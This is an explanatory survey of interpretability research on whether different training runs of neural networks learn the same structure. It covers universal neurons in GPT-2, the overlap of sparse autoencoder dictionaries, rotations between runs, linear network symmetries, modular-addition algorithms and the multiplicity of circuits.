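In language models, most individual neurons have no close match in another run. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) studied GPT-2 models of two sizes, with five random seeds for each size. They recorded every neuron's activity on 100 million tokens. For each neuron in one model, they then found the most strongly correlated neuron in each of the other four models of the same size.

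Searching through tens of thousands of neurons will turn up some correlation by chance. So they repeated the search after randomly mixing the neurons of each layer, and subtracted the baseline correlation this gave. A neuron with a best correlation of 0.8 and a baseline of 0.2 has an *excess correlation* of 0.6. They called neurons *universal* if their average excess correlation over the four models was above 0.5.

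Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT-2 medium (about 1.3 per cent) met this standard. The share was 4.2 per cent in GPT-2 small and 1.3 per cent in Pythia-160M. A neuron's best match tended to be at a similar depth in the other network, so layers corresponded better than individual neurons did.

In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) followed such neurons through training in the five GPT-2 small models. They compared the models in pairs, instead of averaging over the four other models, and used 5 million tokens. The table gives the share of universal neurons at three checkpoints.

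| Excess correlation above | Step 100,000 | Step 200,000 | Step 300,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 9.6% | 11.0% | 11.3% |
| 0.5 | 4.7% | 5.6% | 5.7% |
| 0.6 | 2.0% | 2.4% | 2.4% |

The share of universal neurons depends much more on the threshold than on the checkpoint. More than 80 per cent of the universal neurons were still universal at the next checkpoint, and more than 90 per cent in the last two layers. The measure tracks whether a neuron still has a counterpart, but not whether the counterpart is the same one. The first checkpoint is a quarter of the way through training, so the results can't show when most of these neurons acquired their function.

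Nandan and colleagues report that switching off the universal neurons changed the models' predictions much more than switching off the others. This result is hard to interpret, because the others make up about 95 per cent of the neurons, and removing that many should normally do severe damage.

### What a low match rate rules out

If two GPT-2 runs differed only by relabelling, every neuron in one run would have a partner in the other with a correlation of 1. The low match rate is therefore strong evidence that these runs are not relabelled copies of each other, but much weaker evidence that they represent different things.

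Two runs can learn the same features without having matching neurons, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated features, and the activity for one feature is often spread over many neurons. Suppose each neuron responds equally strongly to ten independent features, and the two runs divide the same features among their neurons differently. If a neuron shares two of its ten features with its best match in the other run, their correlation is only 0.2. Neither neuron would count as universal, although every feature is present in both runs.

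The neurons' activation statistics fit this explanation. Gurnee and colleagues found that universal neurons are usually inactive and occasionally very active, as expected of a neuron that detects one rare feature. The activity of other neurons before the nonlinearity is roughly Gaussian, which is typical of a sum of many independent contributions.

If two runs divide features among their neurons differently, no symmetry of the network relates them, so they would be different networks in the strict sense even if they used the same features. Checking whether they use the same features requires comparing directions instead of neurons.

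### Dictionaries of features

A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that researchers train to find such directions in another network's activity. Its *encoder* turns a vector of activity into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all zero. Its *decoder* rebuilds the original vector by adding up one direction for each nonzero number. The directions form a *dictionary*, and each entry, called a *latent*, ideally stands for one understandable feature, such as a percentage sign after a number.

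Researchers have to match the entries of two dictionaries before comparing them, as they do with neurons. A more serious complication is that the dictionaries can contain different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained several autoencoders on a single language model, using the same data in the same order and varying only the autoencoders' starting weights. They counted an entry as shared if matching by encoder and matching by decoder paired it with the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both.

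Two dictionaries with about 32,000 entries each, trained on one layer of Pythia-160M, shared 42 per cent of their features. Two with about 131,000 entries each, trained on a layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30 per cent. The models differ in other ways too, but larger dictionaries also overlapped less within Pythia-160M. Allowing more entries to be active at once also reduced the overlap, while longer training increased it. Among nine dictionaries for the same Pythia layer, about 35 per cent of the entries in a typical one had no partner in any of the other eight.

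Autoencoders that limit activity with a penalty agreed more across seeds than those that keep a fixed number of the strongest entries. Earlier studies of GPT-2 that found more than 90 per cent agreement used penalties and smaller dictionaries.

Some unshared entries were easy to interpret, including one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. So an entry missing from one dictionary may still correspond to something in the network. If two dictionaries of one network share 42 per cent of their entries, a similar overlap between dictionaries from two runs is no evidence that the runs differ. Comparing runs therefore needs a baseline from several autoencoders trained on the network from a single run.

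Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, offer an explanation for the effect of dictionary size. If a network's activity is a sum of a few features from a fixed set, under suitable conditions a small dictionary should find the most common features, and a larger one should keep these and add rarer ones. They tested this on two models that turn texts into vectors, using dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 entries. About 70 per cent of the directions in the 4,096-entry dictionaries had a match in every larger dictionary.

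These results are compatible with those of Paulo and Belrose. Seventy per cent of 4,096 is about 2,900 directions, or 2 per cent of a dictionary with 131,072 entries. Larger dictionaries can therefore share the same core of directions while their overall overlap falls, because most of the additional entries stand for rare features. Dictionaries that Peng and colleagues trained on different texts shared 26 to 59 per cent of their directions. But each comparison is between dictionaries of a single trained network, so it tests the tool's reliability and cannot show whether two training runs develop the same features.

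### Carrying a dictionary from one run to another

McCann compared nine runs of Pythia-70m, each with a different seed, using a dictionary trained on the first run's residual stream. He applied the dictionary to the other eight runs, before and after rotating their activity to match the first run's as closely as possible. He measured reconstruction quality by *explained variance*, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for always guessing the average. A value of −2.11 means that the squared error is about three times that of always guessing the average.

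| Measure, range over places in the network | Without rotation | After one rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | −2.11 to 0.75 | 0.85 to 0.99 |
| Average correlation between a feature's activity in the two runs | 0.01 to 0.08 | 0.25 to 0.44 |
| Features with a correlation above 0.5 | 0 to 8% | 15 to 51% |

A single matrix for each pair of runs and place in the network makes the dictionary usable in another run. This is good evidence that the runs share much of the geometry of their activity. The evidence that individual features match is weaker, because in most places most features did not activate on the same tokens to the same degree, even after rotation.

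High explained variance is also easier to get than it seems. In a small two-layer transformer trained on bracket sequences, McCann found that a dictionary explained 94 to 98 per cent of the variance of random noise with the same averages and covariances as the real activity. After rotation, it explained 98 to 99 per cent of the variance of another run's activity. Much of the variance explained across runs could therefore come from aligning the directions in which activity varies most, even if the runs don't share the same features.

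McCann also used the small transformer to test directly whether alignment makes the weights equal. Five runs shared fixed input and output weights, and McCann searched for the combination of head and neuron permutations, rescalings and rotations that best aligned them. The runs' outputs were already nearly identical, but after alignment the average squared difference in each pair's worst-matching weight matrix was still between 0.26 and 0.30, above the limit of 0.001 set in advance. The effects of switching off components in the first run correlated with those in the other runs at only 0.52 to 0.69.

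Optimising the rotation for both weights and activity did not help. As with the image classifiers, the search may have missed a better alignment. But the simplest interpretation is that the runs produce nearly the same outputs while dividing the computation somewhat differently inside the network.

### Is the rotation uniformly random?

McCann's claim that these rotations are uniformly random is stronger than the claim that a rotation aligns the runs. Some of the evidence for uniform randomness would look the same if the runs differed only in how their units were labelled.

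The first piece of evidence is the distance of the fitted rotation R from the identity matrix I. For a space of d dimensions,

‖R − I‖² = 2d − 2 × (sum of the diagonal entries of R).

The measured distance, which averaged 31.99, can't distinguish a uniformly random rotation from a random relabelling of the coordinates. For a random rotation, the diagonal entries of R nearly cancel, so the distance is about √(2d), which is 32 for d = 512. If R only renumbered the coordinates and flipped some signs at random, one coordinate would keep its number on average, and all the other diagonal entries would be zero. The distance would then typically be 31.97, 32 or 32.03, depending on whether a coordinate kept its number and whether its sign flipped.

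The eigenvalues of R have the same weakness. They lie on a circle, and McCann found them spread around it as evenly as for uniformly random rotations. But the eigenvalues of a random relabelling are also spread almost evenly. For example, if a relabelling moves 300 coordinates in one cycle, that cycle contributes 300 equally spaced eigenvalues. With 512 eigenvalues per matrix, the statistical test would have little power to distinguish a random relabelling from a random rotation.

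The distance from the fitted rotations to the nearest permutation is more informative. It was 29.6, close to the value for a uniformly random rotation. A plain relabelling would give 0, and a relabelling with random signs would give about 22.6. So the fitted rotations are not just relabellings, and most coordinates of one run correspond to mixtures of coordinates in another.

It doesn't establish that every orientation is equally likely. If ten of the 512 coordinates matched exactly between runs and the rest were randomly rotated, the distance to the nearest permutation would fall by only about 0.3. A few axes could realistically match, since Elhage, Lasenby and Olah found a few extreme coordinates, which they provisionally attributed to Adam. A sharper test would check whether R sends the extreme coordinates of one run to those of another.

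The fit can also make R look more random than the true relation between the runs. The distance counts all 512 axes equally, even those along which activity hardly varies. The data barely constrain how to rotate those axes, so the fitted rotation there may largely reflect noise. This applies most to the first place in the network that McCann examined, where activity is confined to very few directions.

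Another of his results is hard to reconcile with a random rotation. He trained separate dictionaries on different runs and compared their decoder directions without rotating them. In the middle layers, the best match for each direction had an average cosine similarity of 0.91 to 0.93. If the runs' activity differed by a random rotation, the best match among 4,096 unrelated directions in 512 dimensions would have a similarity of about 0.16. One possible explanation is that the autoencoders started from the same random weights and many of their directions barely moved in training. Paulo and Belrose suspect that a shared starting point caused the high agreement between dictionaries in another study. Repeating the comparison with independently initialised autoencoders would show whether the match comes from the language models or the autoencoders.

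## What shows that two runs developed the same structure?

"The same structure" can mean at least five things, and evidence for one of them is often weak evidence for the others. The table lists the five claims from weakest to strongest.

| Claim | Meaning | Supporting evidence | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Both runs compute the same outputs | Agreement on individual test items, or similar probabilities for every possible answer | How each run computes them, and when it learned to |
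| Order | Both runs acquired the same functions in the same sequence | Onsets of several functions in each run, with a high rank correlation | Which components carry the functions, and by what method |
| Role | The same kinds of component do the same jobs | Heads or neurons that pass the same test, and whose removal damages the same function | What information they pass on, and in what form |
| Representation | A layer's responses match after a rotation or permutation | An alignment fitted on some inputs and scored on others | Weights that don't affect responses to the tested inputs, and all other layers |
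| Weights | Reordering and rotating one run's weights gives the other's | Almost no difference between the weights after alignment | How each run got there |

None of these claims requires a function to have the same unit number in both runs. Only the weights claim implies all the others, and it implies the order claim only if it holds at every checkpoint.

Weaker similarities between two runs don't imply stronger ones. Two runs can end with the same abilities after acquiring them in opposite orders. Two runs can also both learn to add before they learn to multiply, yet add by different methods. Two layers can respond identically to every training image even though their weights differ. If a corner pixel is black (zero) in every training image, the weights attached to it don't affect the layer's response to any of those images.

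### Same outputs, different representations

It is tempting to assume that two networks with identical outputs must represent their inputs in the same way, apart from a rotation. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, show that this is false for two-layer linear networks. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing

W₁ by QW₁ and W₂ by W₂Q⁻¹

leaves the output W₂W₁x unchanged, because Q⁻¹Q cancels. If Q is a rotation, its inverse is Qᵀ and this is ordinary rotation symmetry. Other choices of Q stretch or shear the hidden space.

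Suppose the task is to copy two numbers, so y = x, and the training inputs are (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). The table compares a plain solution with the one produced by a shear Q with rows (1, 2) and (0, 1).

| | Plain network | Sheared network |
|---|---|---|
| Rows of W₁ | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (1, 2) and (0, 1) |
| Rows of W₂ | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (1, −2) and (0, 1) |
| Hidden response to (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
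| Hidden response to (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (2, 1) |
| Cosine between these responses | 0 | 0.89 |
| Output for the input (3, 5) | (3, 5) | (3, 5) |
| Expected loss with noise of size 0.1 on the inputs | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Expected loss with noise of size 0.1 on every weight | 0.020 | 0.060 |

The two networks give the same output for every input, but their hidden responses differ. The plain network's responses to (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at a right angle, while the sheared network's are about 27 degrees apart. Rotations preserve angles, so no rotation can remove this difference. The linear CKA between the two networks' hidden responses is 0.73, and no two-unit solution to this task can score below 0.71 against the plain network.

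The last two rows show how the difference between the networks affects their sensitivity to noise. Noise on the inputs passes through the product W₂W₁, which is the same in both networks. Noise on W₁ is multiplied by W₂, and noise on W₂ is multiplied by the hidden responses, so larger weights in W₂ and larger hidden responses amplify weight noise. Braun and colleagues prove that, in general, sensitivity to input noise depends only on the product, while sensitivity to weight noise depends on how the network divides the product between its layers.

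The similarities between inputs are unique if a network solves the task with the smallest possible sum of squared weights. Its weights must then have the form R√S Vᵀ and U√S Rᵀ, where R is a rotation. The linear network in the theory of learning order reaches this form from small balanced weights, so two seeds of that network share a representation up to rotation.

Gradient descent with very small steps can't produce the sheared network from small starting weights, because it conserves the matrix W₁W₁ᵀ − W₂ᵀW₂. This matrix is close to zero when the starting weights are small, but its entries are 4 and −4 for the sheared network. Braun and colleagues describe which solutions exist, whatever the training method. Their result shows that identical outputs can't rule out differences this large between ordinary seeds, but it doesn't show that such differences occur.

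They tested the idea on a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden neurons, trained to recognise handwritten digits. They changed the weights so that the hidden responses to 1,024 training images, plotted together, formed a picture of two elephants, without changing the predicted class of any training image. They also found changes that kept the whole input-output function the same, such as adding neurons with outgoing weights of zero. These changed how similar the hidden responses to different inputs were and, in most cases, made the network more sensitive to weight noise.

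### How much identical outputs do establish

If two runs give exactly equal output probabilities, this constrains how their last hidden layers can differ. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) studies networks that score each possible answer y by the dot product of a vector f(x) for the input and a vector g(y) for the answer, then turn the scores into probabilities. Language models such as GPT-2 work this way.

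In such a network, the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of two answers is (g(y₁) − g(y₂)) · f(x). If two networks give equal probabilities, this number is the same in both. With M independent pairs of answers, where M is the length of f(x), there are M equations:

L₁ᵀf₁(x) = L₂ᵀf₂(x).

The columns of L₁ are the differences between answer vectors in the first network, and the columns of L₂ are those in the second. If both matrices are invertible, then f₁(x) = Af₂(x), with the same matrix A for every x.

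Because A can be any invertible matrix, this relation is weaker than the representation claim, and it holds only for the layer just before the output. It also requires at least M + 1 possible answers. A language model with 512 coordinates and tens of thousands of tokens meets this condition, but a ten-class image classifier with 512 coordinates does not. The probabilities from two real runs are similar but not identical, so a linear map relates their hidden layers only approximately, if at all.

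### Two ways to add on a circle

Nonlinear networks can also reach the same answers through different steps. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small networks to add two numbers modulo 59, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 59. Many of the networks placed each number a on a circle at the angle wa, where w is a whole multiple of 2π/59. From there the researchers identified two algorithms:

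- The *Clock* algorithm adds the two angles, as one does when reading a clock. This requires multiplication, because cos(wa + wb) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb). The score for a candidate answer c is cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest for the correct answer.
- The *Pizza* algorithm averages the two points. Their midpoint lies on the line through the centre at half the summed angle. An operation similar to taking absolute values, which ReLU neurons can perform, then doubles that angle. The score is |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

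The extra factor in the Pizza score depends on the difference between the inputs. On a 12-hour dial, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, as are 2 and 8. The midpoint of each pair is the centre of the dial, so the algorithm can't distinguish their sums, 8 and 10. Networks compensate by using several circles with different values of w. In the main Pizza network, one circle gave 32.8 per cent accuracy and three gave 91.4 per cent.

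Zhong and colleagues measured how much the correct answer's score varies among pairs with the same difference a − b, relative to its variation over all pairs. This ratio was 0.17 in the main Pizza network and 0.85 in the main Clock network. The output scores therefore distinguished the two networks, which accuracy would not have done.

The choice between the algorithms depended mainly on the architecture. With fixed, uniform attention the networks used Pizza, and with ordinary learned attention they used Clock. When the researchers mixed the two kinds of attention, the networks switched from one algorithm to the other over a narrow range of proportions. The starting weights could also affect which algorithm a network learned. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers that reached perfect accuracy arranged the numbers on circles. Others used lines or more complicated curves.

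In the later paper *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) dispute that Clock and Pizza are really different, describing both as versions of one procedure. Each group of neurons narrows the answer to candidates that are close together on one circle, and the network combines the groups to leave a single answer. The paper proves that a number of circles proportional to the logarithm of the modulus is enough, and trained networks fit this prediction.

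In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) compared hundreds of trained networks, including the models that Zhong and colleagues had published. Before the nonlinearity, the neurons for one circle formed nearly the same flat disc in the Clock and Pizza networks, and two directions explained more than 99 per cent of their variance. Neurons in the Clock networks also responded most strongly when a and b were close together, which Zhong and colleagues had treated as a sign of the Pizza algorithm. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock algorithm is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in practice.

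This is strong evidence that the first layers match, but the published models still differ in how their output scores depend on a − b. Whether the networks "use the same algorithm" depends on how detailed the description of the algorithm is. A claim about role should therefore include the level of description as well as the test.

### Differences that would also separate identical networks

The opposite mistake is to conclude from superficial differences that two runs have different structures. Suppose someone shuffles the 512 neurons of a layer, together with their connections, and compares the shuffled network with the original. The two compute exactly the same function, yet three common measures make them look unrelated:

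- Almost every function is in a different unit.
- The correlation between neurons with the same number is, on average, about the same as between two different neurons of the layer.
- If the neurons' weight vectors are roughly perpendicular to each other, the distance between the two weight matrices is about 1.41 times the length of either one, as it would be for two unrelated matrices.

A measure can't show whether two runs developed the same structure if it gives the same result for a shuffled copy of a network as for an unrelated network. A high loss barrier measured before alignment has this weakness because it can occur in both cases.

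A failed alignment is good evidence of a real difference only if the method can find an alignment where one exists. An experimenter can check this by shuffling or rotating the units in a copy of one run, adding some noise to its weights, and testing whether the method recovers the shuffle or rotation. If it does but still fails to align the two original runs, the networks probably differ.

### One circuit or many?

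For larger models, researchers often compare *circuits*, the sets of components and connections that carry out one behaviour. Automatic methods search for a small set of connections, or *edges*, that can do the task without the rest of the network. Recent results suggest that one network can have many circuits for the same behaviour, which makes it harder to compare two runs.

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for different circuits in GPT-2 that perform the name-completion task described earlier. After finding one circuit, they repeated the search with a penalty for reusing its edges. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 of the model's roughly 32,500 edges, and each gave the right name every time when run alone. They shared only 96 edges, compared with about 46 expected from the chance-overlap formula if the edges were interchangeable. The researchers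 also found a circuit with only three edges, and they could still find good circuits after excluding any one of those edges from the search.

However, each of the two large circuits mattered to the intact network. When Chen and colleagues removed one and kept everything else, accuracy fell to about 46 per cent, close to guessing, although more than 90 per cent of the other circuit's edges were still in place. So a circuit that can do the task alone doesn't necessarily take over when another is missing. The search was designed to favour different circuits, so it shows how different valid circuits can be, not how often ordinary searches find different ones.

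In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for copying a token from an earlier repetition, using words of different frequency. Circuits for rare and common words differed in their edges, but edges found for one group of words also worked for the others. In models with more than 70 million weights, a core shared by most conditions recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. Repeated searches on the same group of words also gave different circuits, and the researchers conclude that the search samples from a set of interchangeable circuits.

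To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to follow two different rules depending on a cue. In these models, the method found circuits that differed in both edges and function. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied the analysis choices used to find a circuit and reports that the resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable. Whether different circuits do the same thing therefore has to be tested, not assumed.

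The method used to find a circuit can affect the result more than the task does. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, applied two discovery methods to the same models and tasks. Circuits that the two methods found for the same task shared only 23 per cent of their combined heads and neuron blocks, while circuits that one of the methods found for two different tasks shared 56 per cent. *Certified Circuits* (2026) notes that replacing the examples used to find a circuit with equivalent ones can also produce a substantially different circuit.

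If circuits from two runs share 30 per cent of their edges, and circuits from two searches on one run also share 30 per cent, the comparison has measured only the instability of the search. To show that the runs differ, the experimenter has to use the same method and examples for both, search each run several times, and find clearly less overlap between runs than within each run. Heads also have to be matched across runs before edges are compared, because an edge from head 4.2 to head 5.3 has no meaning in another run until both heads have a counterpart there. Even then, lower overlap shows only that the runs favour different circuits. To find out whether the circuits do different things, the experimenter has to transfer them between runs or test them on new inputs.

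### Head 5.3 in one run and head 5.9 in the other

Suppose a paper reports an induction head in each of two runs, both with 12 layers of 12 heads. The induction head is at layer 5, head 3 in one run and at layer 5, head 9 in the other. These heads first passed the threshold on an attention test for induction at steps 900 and 1,100, respectively.

The different head numbers are not evidence against shared structure. If each run had one such head in a layer of 12, the numbers would differ by chance 11 times out of 12. The shared layer is some evidence for shared structure, but less than the 1 in 12 odds of a random match suggest, because induction heads tend to appear at similar depths. The similar onsets suggest similar timing, but with checkpoints as widely spaced as Pythia's, the same heads would appear to have onsets at steps 1,000 and 2,000.

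| Claim | Support from the two heads | What would add support |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Indirect, because the paper measured attention and not outputs | Accuracy and probabilities on repeated text in both runs |
| Order | None, because one function has no order | Onsets of several functions in many seeds |
| Role | Partial, because both heads pass the same attention test | Ablation in both runs |
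| Representation | None | Transfer after alignment |
| Weights | None | Comparison of the aligned weights |

*Ablation*, which means removing a component's contribution, would test whether the two heads do the same job. If they do, removing either should make its model worse at continuing repeated text, and more so than removing another head from the same layer. It should also do much less damage to other abilities. Li and Subramani show why this second control matters. When they removed the heads and neuron blocks that one method had identified for a task, accuracy on that task fell only 0.7 percentage points more than when they removed those identified for other tasks.

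The kind of ablation also matters. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, selected 12 neurons in a small language model that answered questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27 per cent, but giving them the values they had on other questions changed almost nothing. The model needed the nearly constant signal these neurons carried, though there was no sign that the signal was specific to the question. A better test of the two induction heads would therefore replace each head's output with its output on text without repetition.

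A small effect from removing a head wouldn't prove that the head has no role, because other heads can compensate. Chen and colleagues note that GPT-2 has backup heads that stay mostly inactive until someone removes the main ones. Removing several candidate heads together can check for this. Ablating at several checkpoints also helps, because a function can move from one head to another later in training.

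Transferring a head's output from one run to the other would test the representation claim. The experimenter fits a rotation between the two runs' residual streams on one set of documents, then gives both runs new repeated text. The experimenter replaces the output of head 5.9 in the second run with the rotated output of head 5.3 from the first. If the second run still continues the repetition, but fails when it receives another head's output or a randomly rotated one, the two heads write equivalent information in matching directions. If the transfer works only with a general invertible matrix, the heads are related more like the plain and sheared networks. Either result would apply only to these two heads.

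More seeds would test the order claim if the experimenter also follows other functions, at least one of which is neither a prerequisite of induction nor built on it. If each run were equally likely to learn that function or induction first, two runs would agree on the order half the time, but ten runs would all agree only once in 512 cases. More seeds would also show whether a gap of 200 steps is typical, which two runs can't.

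Testing the claim about the weights requires comparing the weights themselves. The two heads' query-key and value-output products can be compared after the same rotation, and a close match would support the claim for this pair of heads. For the claim to hold across the whole network, every other head and neuron would also have to match, which is unlikely because few neurons in GPT-2 have a close counterpart in another run.
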